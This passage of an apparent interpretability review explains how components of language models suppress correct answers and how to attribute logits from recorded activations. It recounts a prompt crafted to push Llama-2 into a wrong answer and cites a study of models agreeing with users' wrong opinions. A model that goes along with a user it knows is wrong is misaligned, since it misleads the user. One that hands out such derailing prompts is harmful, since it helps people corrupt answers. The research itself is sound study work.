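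They found that just before the model names the second city, the MLP blocks in the middle and later layers raise the logits of all three cities, including Beijing, which it has already named. From about layer 28 of 32, the attention blocks lower Beijing's logit, and the MLP blocks lower it further. Before the third city, the same layers lower the logits of both Beijing and Shanghai.

To see which tokens in the prompt caused this, Yan and Jia separated the part of each attention write that came from the earlier answers. In the late layers, this part lowered the logits of those answers. The researchers also blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answers and measured how the MLP writes changed. The MLPs now gave the earlier answers higher logits, so they had been amplifying the attention heads' suppression. However, they gave the new answers lower logits, which suggests that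 "Beijing" in the prompt also helps the model recall "Shanghai". Blocking attention to the earlier answers would therefore remove some of the support for the right answer too.

In these lists the suppressed token is a wrong answer, so suppressing it raises the target's margin. Suppression could have the opposite effect when two answers start with the same token. If a list of American cities already contains "San Francisco" and the next answer should be "San Diego", both may begin with the token "San", and suppressing the repeat would also lower the target's score. This is a prediction from the mechanism. Yan and Jia used one prompt template for each model and dataset, and did not analyse the incorrect lists. Their measurements require the unembedding matrix, and blocking attention also requires live access to the model.

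### A word that the model must not say

A user can also instruct a model to suppress the right answer. In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) told Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully in one word, but never to say a given word. They gave the model each fact in two prompts that differ only in the forbidden word, so any difference in the model's activations comes from that word. For "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of", one prompt forbids the right answer, "California", and the other forbids a wrong answer, such as "Florida", or an irrelevant word, such as "floor".

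Forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Wang and colleagues analyzed only the facts that the model answered correctly without the ban and for which the ban reduced that answer's odds by a factor of at least 100.

They divided the final state at the last position into 1,057 writes: one from the initial embedding, 1,024 from attention heads and 32 from MLP blocks. Then they started from the run in which the right answer was allowed, swapped in one component's write from the run in which it was forbidden, and calculated how much the right answer's log-odds changed. The log-odds of a probability *p* are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). With *w*_c for the write of component *c*,

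importance of *c* = average of [log-odds with *w*_c from the forbidden run and all other writes from the allowed run − log-odds with all writes from the allowed run]

The components with the most negative values are the strongest suppressors. The method ignores how a swapped write would affect later components, so they don't have to be rerun. In principle, an investigator could therefore rank a closed model's components using recorded writes, the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix. Wang and colleagues demonstrated the method only on open models.

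Swapping in the top 35 components together (28 heads and 7 MLP blocks) suppressed the right answer as strongly as swapping in all 1,057. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of the model have many more components but needed about the same number, 36 and 34. The components at the bottom of the ranking also matter. They raise the right answer's score, so the top 35 only have to match the net effect of all 1,057.

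The replacement answers suggest that the model lowers the correct answer's score rather than raising the score of a particular alternative. For example, if the top four tokens without the ban are "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", then with "Football" forbidden the model answers "Tennis", the first token on the list that isn't a version of the forbidden word.

The suppressing heads had some features in common with L10H7. The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word an average of 19.6% of their attention, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. They also attended to it more when it was the right answer, which is expected if the model's own prediction is part of the trigger. But the top head, L18H9, gave the forbidden word 57.1% of its attention, while L31H27, another of the most important heads, gave it only 0.04%. A head outside the top 35 attended to the word more than L31H27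 did and had a stronger tendency to lower the score of whatever it attended to. Attention to a word is therefore a poor way to identify the heads that suppress it. Wang and colleagues could not fully explain the attention of any of these heads.

Although their explanation was partial, the researchers used it to predict a failure. They noticed that one of the suppressing heads, L27H29, tends to attend to "California" even when another word is forbidden. So they forbade "floor", asked about the Golden Gate Bridge, and changed the opening of the instructions to "You are an obedient assistant from California". The probability of the right answer, "California", fell from 96.3% to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer, even though the added words "from California" should, if anything, make the right answer more likely.

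They then restored the right answer by replacing the writes of the top suppressors with their writes from the run without the added words.

| Writes replaced | Probability of "California" |
|---|---|
| None | 17.7% |
| Top suppressing head | 37.3% |
| Top three heads | 59.9% |
| Top three heads and top four MLP blocks | 94.3% |

This is one of the clearest cases of a wrongly suppressed target token. Without the two added words, the model gives the right answer with near certainty. The prompt does not forbid that answer, and removing the suppressors' response to the added words brings it back. However, the evidence comes from a single prompt. A similar attack worked on the 13-billion-parameter model, which answered "Sure thing!" instead of "California". Wang and colleagues found none for the 70-billion-parameter model, but they had not examined its heads in the same detail and say they may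 not have tried hard enough. Anyone with output access could run such a prompt and see the answer change, but Wang and colleagues found theirs by studying the heads.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a concept is easier to recover from a model's internal states when the prompt forbids it than when the prompt never mentions it. The effect persisted when the prompt described the concept without naming it, so the word's presence cannot fully explain it. This fits a mechanism that lowers a token's score without removing the concept from the internal states. As with probes, though, the result doesn't show that the answer would return if the suppression stopped.

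### Heads that copy a wrong answer

A head can also lower the target's margin by raising a rival token's score. In *Overthinking the Truth* (2023), Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt prompted models with up to 40 labelled examples, followed by a new item to classify. In the main experiment, every label was wrong in a consistent way. For instance, positive film reviews were labelled "negative" and vice versa.

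Across 14 datasets, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, correctly classified an average of 65.5% of items after correct examples and 37.4% after wrong ones. On tasks with more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples implied.

Setting the output of every attention head after layer 16 to zero raised accuracy after wrong examples to 47.6%. Doing the same to the MLP blocks raised it only to 38.0%. Accuracy after correct examples hardly changed in either case. Removing the late heads helped less in GPT-2 XL, where accuracy rose from 42.0% to 46.1%, and did not help in the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, where accuracy fell from 45.2% to 44.4%.

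Halawi and colleagues attributed the effect in GPT-J to what they call false induction heads. Such a head attends to the labels of earlier examples, prefers the labels of examples that belong to the same class as the new item, and raises the logits of the labels it attends to. If the examples label "tomato", "garlic" and "kale" as "sport", and the new item is "beet", the head attends to the three occurrences of "sport" and makes "sport" more likely. They scored every head for the first two properties:

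score = attention to labels in the same true class − (attention to labels in other classes) / (number of labels − 1)

They calculated this score on a small artificial dataset and took the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the model's heads. On that dataset, these heads raised the false label's logit by an average of 6.5 more than the correct label's. For random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04.

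Zeroing the five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the gap in accuracy between correct and wrong examples across the 14 datasets, with little effect on accuracy after correct examples. Zeroing five random heads did almost nothing. Zeroing all the late heads narrows the gap between the averages above from 28.1 points to 16.9, a reduction of 40%, so the five heads seem to account for nearly all of the late heads' contribution to the gap.

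Even so, most of the gap remained. When only half of the examples were wrong, removing the five heads closed 15.1% of it on average, and on some datasets the gap grew. Halawi and colleagues suggest they may have missed some of the responsible components. They also note that replacing a head's output with zero can put the model in a state it never normally reaches, and that replacing it with an average might be better.

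Computing the scores requires only attention weights and the examples' known classes, while setting heads to zero requires access to the model as it runs. A provider could therefore allow both steps without releasing the model's weights, by letting outsiders read attention and edit heads. Halawi and colleagues worked only with open models.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which the examples in the prompt add one to each correct sum, and identified two further groups of heads that help models follow false examples. Copying from examples can also be the right behaviour. If a user wants each sum increased by one, the answer that follows the examples is the target, and heads that steer the model towards it raise the margin.

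### Copying comes first in training

If some heads copy words and others suppress copying, a model might learn one before the other. McDougall and colleagues had suggested examining checkpoints, copies of a model saved during training, to see whether negative heads form at the same time as copying. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, did something close to this with the 160-million, 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each.

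The test used the same kind of sentence, in which the right name, "John", appears once and the wrong one, "Mary", appears twice. All three models started near chance, then preferred "Mary" for a period, and ended up strongly preferring "John". At its lowest point, the smallest model chose correctly between the two names only 31.7% of the time, although it was still getting better at predicting text in general.

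To find out why, Dahiya and Blondin selected heads whose removal improved the prediction on one set of prompts and tested them on another. When they replaced these heads' outputs at the low point with averages from sentences that repeated no name, John's margin over Mary improved at all three sizes. They then changed the name that the heads received from Mary's first mention, and the heads' support moved to the new name, so the heads were copying the name they received.

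Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the head that did most to support "John" at the end of training, and traced it back through training. In each mature model, this head attends to the second "Mary" and lowers Mary's logit. At the low point, it hardly attended to "Mary". They then copied the head's final weights into the early model, leaving everything else unchanged, to test whether what the head later learned would have been enough to correct the error.

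| | 160M | 410M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's margin at the low point | −0.753 | −0.702 | −0.543 |
| Change after replacing the copying heads' outputs | +0.804 | +0.285 | +0.381 |
| Suppressing head's attention to the second "Mary" at the low point | 0.9% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| The same at the end of training | 93.4% | 33.6% | 52.7% |
| Early model's margin with the mature head's weights | +0.849 | +1.876 | +0.984 |
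| Share of the total improvement in training that this recovers | 35.3% | 67.9% | 40.5% |

One head's weights were enough to reverse the average preference, but not to reproduce the fully trained model. The fully trained model doesn't depend on that head alone, either. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced the head's output at the end of training, the margin fell by 1.59 to 2.66, but the models still chose the right name 78% to 99% of the time.

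These margins compare only two names. At the low point of the smallest model, "Mary" had an average probability of 2.4% and "John" 1.2%, and other tokens ranked above both. A positive margin over "Mary" would therefore not have been enough to make the model output "John".

The order of events fits the theory that heads learn to suppress copying because other heads already copy too much. However, Dahiya and Blondin did not test this by altering the training, and they say the training data could explain the order instead. They found similar reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo, another open model, but did not establish that the same kinds of heads were responsible. The experiment needs more access than any other in this area because it requires both the final weights and checkpoints from early in training.

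### One head, both signs

The mature heads in Pythia help by lowering a wrong name's score, while L10H7 lowers the right name's score in the same kind of sentence. A single head in a fully trained model can also help on some completions and hurt on others. L10H7 helps on average, but McDougall and colleagues found that it lowers the correct token's probability on almost as many OpenWebText completions as it raises it. Most heads in the last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of completions. Two heads, L8H10 and L9H5, are harmful on most completions but still help on average because their gains are larger than their losses.

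Yan and Jia found something similar in individual heads in their list experiments. They counted a head as promoting a token if the logit it gave that token was more than one standard deviation above the average for heads in its layer, and as suppressing it if the logit was more than one standard deviation below. Heads that promoted the subject or the answers more often also suppressed them more often, and most heads did a moderate amount of both. Yan and Jia conclude only that recall and suppression "may not be independent". They are right to be cautious, because a head with large writes will cross both thresholds more often than a head with small ones, whatever its function.

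The role of a position in the text can also reverse during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the smallest Pythia model's internal state at the second "Mary" with random numbers. This raised John's margin by 0.92 at the low point of training but lowered it by 4.13 at the end, because by then the model was using the repetition to rule out "Mary".

A head that suppresses the correct token on one set of prompts may not be safe to delete, or to scale down permanently to make the model rely on its memory instead of the prompt. Averaging over a mixed set of prompts can also hide a head's effect. A head that lowers the margin by 3 on half of the prompts and raises it by 3 on the other half has an average effect of zero, although it may decide the answer on every prompt.

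## Loss of correct answers in the last layers

Heads like L10H7 act on particular words, but several papers report a broader effect in which the correct answer leads in a model's middle layers and then loses probability in the last few. An early version of this finding came from BERT, an older Google model that fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) trained a separate output decoder for each layer of BERT. They estimated that about 24% of the knowledge they could recover was in intermediate layers, and that the last layer alone understated what the model had stored.

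For next-token models, most of the evidence comes from the logit lens. A lens shows what information a layer's state contains, but *PatchLens* (2026) points out that this may differ from what the model uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that middle layers may not hold information in the format the output layer needs. A fall on a lens plot is therefore a good reason to intervene on the late layers, but only some of the papers did so.

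### Capital cities in GPT-2 and Llama-2

Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) give the most detailed account of how correct answers are lost in the last layers, in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. They combined 15 countries with 15 templates, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", to make 225 prompts. In a second task, the models had to name the company that developed a product, such as the iPhone. They ran both tasks on models ranging from three sizes of GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

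In GPT-2 Small, the country's name becomes prominent at layer 9, and the capital overtakes it at layer 10. The probabilities of both then fall sharply before the output. Merullo and colleagues earlier tracked the capital's rank instead of its probability, and reported that it stayed at the top through the last layers. Lv and colleagues argue that the decline did not show up in the rank. If so, a capital can lose much of its probability and still be the model's first choice.

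L10H7, though an obvious candidate, contributed little to the loss of the correct answer. When Lv and colleagues removed the country's identity from the outputs of L10H7 and another negative head, L11H10, the capital's probability rose only slightly. The heads mainly suppressed the country's name, which fits copy suppression, since "France" is in the prompt and "Paris" is not.

The researchers instead traced the fall to two effects in the last layer. First, most of its heads put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt. These heads still produce output, although other researchers have taken this pattern to mean that a head is idle. Some of them push the prediction towards frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the full stop, which dilutes the signal for the capital. Blocking any single head did not remove the fall, so many heads seem to contribute.

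The second effect comes from the last MLP block. To isolate it, Lv and colleagues approximated the block's write with a linear regression:

*m* ≈ *b* + Σ_h *w*_h *a*_h + *w*_r *r*

Here *m* is what the MLP adds to the residual stream, *a*_h is what head *h* in the same layer adds, and *r* is the residual stream entering the layer. Each *w* is a single number, and the intercept *b* is a vector that is the same for every prompt. The MLP amplifies head *h*'s contribution when *w*_h is positive and partly cancels it when *w*_h is negative. In the last layer, most of the *w*_h were positive, so the MLP reinforced the heads' dilution of the answer.

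The intercept captures what the MLP adds regardless of the country. In GPT-2 Small, it had a cosine similarity of 0.933 with an average of all readout vectors, weighted by token frequency in text. Lv and colleagues conclude that the block steers the final state towards an "average" token, and they call the whole process an anti-overconfidence mechanism.

The evidence that *b* points *away* from the capital is weaker. Lv and colleagues projected *b* onto the plane that contains the capital's readout vector and the average vector, then compared it with the direction from the capital to the average. The cosine was 0.976 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.661 for GPT-2 Large. High cosines occur by chance more often in a plane than in a space with many dimensions. A random vector in the plane would score at least 0.661 about 27% of the time, and at least 0.976 about 7% of the time. In GPT-2 Small the similarity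 was relatively small. Lv and colleagues call this part of their hypothesis anecdotal, because they lacked the word frequencies to test it outside the GPT-2 family.

The interventions are better evidence than the angles. The researchers made each last-layer head attend only to the current position, so it could no longer bring in anything from the first token. They also subtracted *b* from the stream. The table shows the capital's average probability in GPT-2 Small.

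| Change to the last layer | After the attention block | At the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.41% | 5.53% |
| Heads attend only to the current position | 31.68% | 15.51% |
| The same, with *b* subtracted | 31.68% | 25.93% |

Together the two changes multiplied the capital's odds by about six, but still left 74% of the probability on other tokens. Lv and colleagues don't report how often the capital became the first choice. Neither change removes only the suppression. The first stops the last layer's heads from bringing in any information from earlier positions, useful or not. The second removes whatever the MLP usually adds after "the capital of X is", because every prompt used to fit *b* had roughly that form. Lv and colleagues did not try either change on ordinary text, where the same push towards frequent tokens might help.

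Both repairs also worked on OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. In Llama-2-7B, by contrast, the last-layer heads raised the capital's probability, and only the last MLP block lowered it. The capital's final probability was 29.11% in the base model and 76.60% in the chat version.

That difference suggests that the missing probability goes to "safe" tokens such as "not", which can lead to a true sentence about a capital. GPT-2 Small tends to continue with these tokens when the prompt contains no examples. The late decline is smaller when the prompt includes one or two examples such as "The capital of Italy is Rome". So at least some of the decline reflects uncertainty about whether a city's name comes next, rather than a preference for the wrong city.

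An investigator could fit this regression to a closed model using only recorded activations, if the recordings separate each head's output. Identifying the direction of *b* would also require readout vectors, and both repairs require live access to the model. Lv and colleagues demonstrated all of this only on open models.

### Counting letters

A task whose wrong answers are clearly false avoids the problem of "safe" continuations. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The correct answers were balanced between 1, 2 and 3. The base models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered "1" most of the time, while the Llama ones spread their answers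 almost evenly.

The models nevertheless contained information about the correct count. Linear probes recovered the count from the last token of the word with more than 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words that were not in the probes' training data. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was above 90% for individual tokens in the early layers but stayed below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

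Datta and colleagues then applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong, and tracked a probability gap through the layers:

gap = P(the token that the model finally outputs) − P(the correct token)

They treated a rise in this gap as suppression. The table shows how many percentage points each late block added on average.

| Block | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Second-to-last MLP | 4 | Negligible |
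| Last attention block | 9 | 0.2 |
| Last MLP | 8 | 7.5 |

The paper also says that Qwen's final layer raises the probability of its habitual answer by about 30%, but does not reconcile this with the 9 and 8 points in the table. The results varied a lot between prompts. The larger models and the versions trained to follow instructions showed similar patterns.

These figures show where the wrong answer gains its lead, but a growing gap doesn't show that anything lowered the correct token's probability. If the correct token stays at 20% while "1" rises from 30% to 50%, the gap grows from 10 points to 30. The choice of prompts also makes some growth almost inevitable. When the model gets a prompt wrong, its output is by definition more probable than the correct token, so the gap must end above zero, and it must have grown if neither token had much probability in the middle layers.

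A bias toward answering "1" also operates regardless of which answer is correct, so it helps on the third of prompts where "1" is right. Removing the late blocks would correct the answers to the other prompts only if the model's state before those blocks already favoured the right count.

The model may not have a usable count at the position where it predicts the answer. Probe accuracy drops between the word and the end of the prompt, which suggests that the count only partly reaches that position. Datta and colleagues found no attention head that specialised in carrying it there, and describe the information as spread across many heads. A probe can also find a count in a direction that has no effect on the logits. In either case, the late blocks would be supplying a default answer instead of overriding a correct one.

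Their activation patching offers some support for suppression. When they replaced the activation of one late head in Qwen2.5-3B with its activation from a prompt with a different word or letter, the output moved away from that prompt's answer by 10–15% of the difference between the two prompts. However, they selected prompts on which the model already favoured the right count, while the lens results come from prompts it got wrong. They did not test whether any repair would restore the correct count.

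### The last MLP block of GPT-2 Small

In *Darkness Visible*, a single-author preprint, Balogh (2026) removed neurons from GPT-2 Small's last MLP block, which has 3,072 neurons, and measured the result. The paper contains two removal experiments, which are easy to confuse because each involves 20 neurons.

| | Neurons ranked highest by attribution | Exception-handling neurons |
|---|---|---|
| How Balogh chose them | Separately for each prompt, by their estimated influence on the answer | Once, mainly from which neurons fire together |
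| Test | 20 factual prompts | 204,800 tokens of Wikipedia text |
| Effect of setting them to zero | Target's probability rose by 8.0 points on average | Perplexity rose by 2.1%, from 31.79 to 32.44 |

The attribution method, integrated gradients, adds up how sensitive the answer is to a neuron as the neuron's value goes from zero to its actual level. Earlier researchers had used it to find "knowledge neurons" that supposedly store facts. Removing such neurons raised the target's probability on 17 of the 20 prompts and clearly lowered it on only one, although it should have made the facts harder to recall if the neurons stored them. Balogh concludes that the neurons direct the model towards common function words and that the facts come from the attention heads.

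The exception-handling neurons are active together mainly on the 11.3% of tokens where the model's predictions seem least certain. The 20 neurons are modestly useful on ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss and is higher when predictions are worse.

Balogh reconciles the two results by saying that the exception handler helps with common words at the expense of rare facts. That is plausible, but the experiments don't show it, because Balogh removed different neurons in each. On average, only about five of the 20 attributed neurons for a prompt were exception-handling neurons. Balogh doesn't report how removing the exception handler affects the factual prompts, or how removing the attributed neurons affects ordinary text.

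Another of Balogh's measurements shows why a fall in the right token's probability is a poor test of harm. Seven "consensus" neurons fire on most ordinary text, and the next token tends to be more predictable when more of them fire. When none fired, the last MLP block raised the actual next token's probability by 18.7 points on average. When all seven fired, the block lowered it by 2.0 points. Predictable text is so common that the block lowers the right token's probability by about one point on average across all tokens. Yet even when all seven neurons fired, the block made the model's top prediction right more often, moving the right token into first place 7,674 times and out of it only 3,530 times.

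Neurons within the block can also have opposing effects. After "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", the state before the last MLP block favours "moon". Five exception-handling neurons push it towards "the", and the remaining neurons restore "moon". Balogh found this pattern on 10 of 12 prompts. Examining only those five neurons would suggest that the block suppresses the correct answer, although as a whole it does not.

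### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons in the last layer lower the model's confidence without favouring any particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how two types work.

An entropy neuron has a large output vector that points in a direction with almost no effect on the logits. In GPT-2 Small, about 12 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions barely affect any token's logit. When the neuron writes to these dimensions, it still makes the final state longer. The final normalisation then rescales the state to a standard size, which shrinks everything else in it, including the evidence for each token.

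Suppose the final state has length 3 and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 at right angles to it. The new length is 5, so after normalisation the rest of the state is 3/5 as large as before, and so is every logit. A margin of 2 between the target and the rival becomes 1.2, so the target goes from 7.4 times as likely as the rival to 3.3 times as likely. As with halving the logits, the order of the tokens stays the same.

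To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's value with its average and measured how much the loss changed. They then repeated this with the normalisation scale held fixed. Fixing the scale removed much of the effect for the six entropy neurons they studied in GPT-2 Small, but made no significant difference for random neurons. The direct terms in the margin sum would therefore leave out most of the entropy neurons' effect. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in several other models, including Llama-2-7B.

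Five of those six neurons are among Balogh's 20 exception-handling neurons. Balogh interprets two of them as suppressing wrong candidates and the other three as pushing towards function words. But Stolfo and colleagues found that all five write almost entirely in directions that hardly affect the logits. Some of their apparent steering towards particular words may therefore be a general flattening of the distribution.

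Token-frequency neurons change the ranking as well. They move each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of how common the token is. Stolfo and colleagues define the direction of this change as

*v*_i = log *p*_i − average of log *p* over the vocabulary

where *p*_i is token *i*'s share of the training text. They removed neurons from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, whose training data are public, and then cancelled the part of the change that lay along *v*. For five neurons, this greatly reduced the effect on the loss.

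A neuron's effect on the correct token's margin depends on the token it is compared with. Suppose the correct token is "Helsinki", which is four times as common as "Turku", while "the" is 10,000 times as common as "Helsinki". A neuron that adds 0.2 times each token's log frequency to its logit reduces the margin of "Helsinki" over "the" by 1.8, but raises its margin over "Turku" by 0.3. This neuron could therefore cause the model to continue with "the" instead of naming the city, but it would make the model less likely to name the wrong city.

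One of these neurons in Pythia makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, yet it brings the model's output closer to the actual token frequencies. This is apparently because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) argues that such neurons merely reflect a more basic property of the model. It reports that word frequency corresponds to a direction in the unembedding matrix, so any head or neuron that writes along this direction changes how much the model relies on word frequency. That would fit Lv and colleagues' finding that both the last heads and the last MLP block push towards frequent tokens.

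### Calibration or override

Training may reward a model for lowering the probability of its own correct answers. Suppose a model gives its first choice a probability of 90% but is right only 60% of the time, and the vocabulary has just two tokens. Its average loss is 0.98. If it lowers its confidence to 60%, the average loss falls to 0.67. The change raises the loss by 0.41 each time the first choice is right and lowers it by 1.39 each time it is wrong. To an investigator who examined only the correct answers, the component that lowers confidence would always appear to do harm.

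Stolfo and colleagues found this trade-off in GPT-2 Small, where one of the strongest entropy neurons slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active when text repeats itself. In sequences of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy, limiting the neuron's activation to its earlier average reduced the entropy of the predictions (their spread over possible tokens) by up to 70%. These results are good evidence that the neuron calibrates the model's confidence. The experiments of Lv and colleagues tracked the correct capital and could not show whether the last layer lowers confident errors by as much.

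*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed normalisation from GPT-2 models, which disabled their entropy neurons. The average difference between confidence and accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034, although removing normalisation also changes other things. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that base models and their post-trained versions had nearly the same entropy neurons, so these neurons can't explain why the versions differ in confidence. The gap between the two versions of Llama-2-7B on capitals therefore probably has another cause.

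An answer may also fade in the late layers because it comes later in the reply than the next token. *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs* (Lei and Cooper, 2025) tested Llama models on facts about chemical elements. Probes could still recover a fact in the late layers when the prompt was an unfinished sentence that the fact would complete, but the fact became much harder to recover when the prompt was a question, where the reply might begin with a word such as "The". The loss was smaller in larger models. An investigator who treated the fact as the correct next token would conclude that the model had suppressed it, even though the model might have stated it a few tokens later.

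Lowering a word's probability in the last layers can even be what the user asked for. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) prompted a 28-layer model to avoid a certain word. The word's probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model followed the instruction, but kept rising when it didn't.

The case for harmful override is strongest when something in the prompt misleads the model. *In-Context Fixation* (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B examples with misleading labels. According to the logit lens, the correct answer led on nearly every item in layers 9 to 11, but on none by layer 14. Logit-lens accuracy also fell without the misleading labels, to 49%, so they don't explain about half of the decline. Patching five of the 16 layers closed 89.2% of the gap between the two conditions, which is strong evidence that the correct answer could be recovered. But three of those five layers come before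 the lens shows any decline, and patching the best single layer closed only 6.7% of the gap. The misleading examples therefore seem to affect much of the network, and the last layers may be only where the effect becomes visible.

In larger models, the late fall may not appear. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) used 200 pairs of prompts in which a user states either a correct or a wrong opinion, and measured at each layer how much the user's opinion changed the log-odds of the model's answer. In Gemma-2-2B, this change peaked at 73% of the model's depth and then shrank. In Mistral-7B, it peaked at 94%. In Llama-3.1-70B, it was largest at the final layer, with no sign of a late override.

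These three models come from different developers, so something other than size could explain the contrast. The shrinkage in the smaller models is also ambiguous, because flattening all the logits would reduce the difference in log-odds even if the model's answer stayed the same. Still, the 70-billion-parameter model's result is a reason not to assume that a late fall in GPT-2, or in a model with a few billion parameters, also occurs in the much larger models whose weights are unavailable.

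## Finding suppressors in recorded activations

With a detailed enough log of past runs, an investigator can calculate how much each component's output directly raised or lowered the target's margin. Researchers who have the weights do this routinely and call it direct logit attribution. Without the weights, an investigator lacks the readout vectors but can estimate the difference between two of them from the log.

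### What the log must contain

For each run being studied, the log must contain the residual stream at the last position, before the first block and after every block. Subtracting each state from the next gives what the block between them added to the stream. Some models, including GPT-J and Pythia, run a layer's attention and MLP blocks in parallel on the same input. Subtraction then gives only the sum of the two blocks' outputs, so the log must also contain one of those outputs.

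Saved outputs are also more accurate than outputs computed by subtraction. Programs often store activations in a 16-bit format that rounds each number by up to 0.4%. If a state is 100 times as long as the write, that rounding error could be a large fraction of the write.

The log must also give the scores of the target and the rival, either as logits or as log-probabilities.

In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions, each run requires storing 65 states, which take up about half a megabyte. Runs used only to estimate the readout difference take much less space because they need just the final state and the two scores.

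### Estimating the readout difference

Let *h* be the final state and *s* the scale by which the model divides it during normalisation. In most newer models, *s* is the root mean square of the entries of *h*. The model then multiplies each entry by a fixed number that it learned in training. The investigator doesn't need to know these numbers because, as Ferrando and colleagues explain, one can fold them into the matrix that comes next. They become part of an unknown vector *r*, the readout difference:

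margin = *r* · (*h*/*s*)

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect runs for which the log contains the final state and both scores, and calculate *h*/*s* and the margin for each.
2. Estimate *r* by regressing the margins on the normalised states. If the state has *d* dimensions, this takes at least *d* runs with linearly independent states, meaning that no state is a weighted sum of the others. It takes one more if the model adds a constant to the logits.
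3. For the run under investigation, subtract successive states to get the write *w*_c of each block.
4. Hold *s* at its value in that run and calculate each block's contribution, *r* · *w*_c / *s*.
5. Add up the contributions, including that of the starting embedding. The total should equal the recorded margin, apart from any constant.

(If the model's normalisation also subtracts the average of the entries, the investigator has to do the same to every state and write.)

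A block with a negative contribution is a candidate suppressor relative to a baseline of zero. To use the block's average write over the prompt set as the baseline instead, the investigator subtracts that average before step 4. Both versions measure only the block's direct effect.

This procedure is derived from the transformer's equations, and no one appears to have published a demonstration of it without the weights. Steps 3 to 5 are standard when the readout vectors are available. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) attributes a margin to each layer's update while holding the scale fixed, and *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the same approximation for single logits. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for models that score answers, treats a sum like the one in step 5 as its cleanest test of correctness.

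Step 2 is the hard part. The readout vectors are the same at every position of every text, so each token in a recorded document can provide a sample. If the log contains logits for the whole vocabulary, a few long documents could provide the 4,096 samples. If it contains only the top 20 tokens, the investigator can use only the positions where both "Helsinki" and "Turku" are in the top 20, and there may be far fewer than 4,096 of them.

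### A worked example

Suppose the state has two dimensions. One earlier run ended in the normalised state (1, 1) with a margin of −1, and another ended in (1, −1) with a margin of 3. The entries of *r* must therefore add up to −1, and the first minus the second must be 3, so *r* = (1, −2).

In the run under investigation, the starting embedding is zero, one head writes (2, 0) and one MLP block writes (1, 2). Setting the scale to 1 for the moment gives these contributions:

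| Source | Vector | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Head | (2, 0) | 2 × 1 + 0 × (−2) = +2 |
| MLP block | (1, 2) | 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3 |
| Final state | (3, 2) | 3 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −1 |

The head favours the target, but the MLP block outweighs it, so the MLP block is the candidate suppressor.

Normalisation divides all three figures by the same number. The root mean square of (3, 2) is 2.55, so the contributions become +0.78 and −1.18, and the margin becomes −0.39. With the scale fixed, deleting the MLP's write would leave a margin of +0.78. But the deletion would also change the state to (2, 0), which has a scale of 1.41, so the margin would actually be +1.41 if nothing else changed. Because the scale is always positive, holding it fixed can give the wrong size for the new margin but not the wrong sign, unless the model adds a constant.

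Two earlier runs were enough here because their states pointed in different directions. Suppose instead that every earlier run had ended in the state (3, 2), with a margin of −1 and the same scale of 1. Many values of *r* would fit, and standard regression software would typically return the shortest, (−3/13, −2/13). The head's contribution would then be −0.46 and the MLP's −0.54. The head would wrongly look like a suppressor, but step 5 would not detect the error because the contributions still add up to −1.

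The same could happen in a real model if the sampled prompts are too similar. When two writes cancel in some direction, that direction may hardly appear in the final states, and then the regression can't estimate *r* along it. A good check is to measure how much of each write lies outside the space that the sampled states span. Predicting the margins of other, similar prompts would not reveal the problem.

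### Heads and neurons

An investigator can divide a block's contribution further with another regression. According to Ferrando and colleagues, each head first forms a weighted sum of value vectors, then multiplies it by its own part of an output matrix. If the log contains that weighted sum, *z*_h, for every head, then

*r* · *w*_attention = Σ_h *q*_h · *z*_h

where each *q*_h is an unknown vector. Step 4 provides the left-hand side for many positions, so regression can estimate the *q*_h, and head *h* contributes *q*_h · *z*_h / *s*. A layer with 32 heads and 128 numbers per head has 4,096 unknowns, and each layer needs its own regression.

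If the log has attention weights but not the *z*_h, the investigator can replace each *z*_h with the attention-weighted sum of the block's normalised inputs. That raises the number of unknowns to 131,072 per layer (32 × 4,096). The regression also can't separate two heads that always attend to the same positions.

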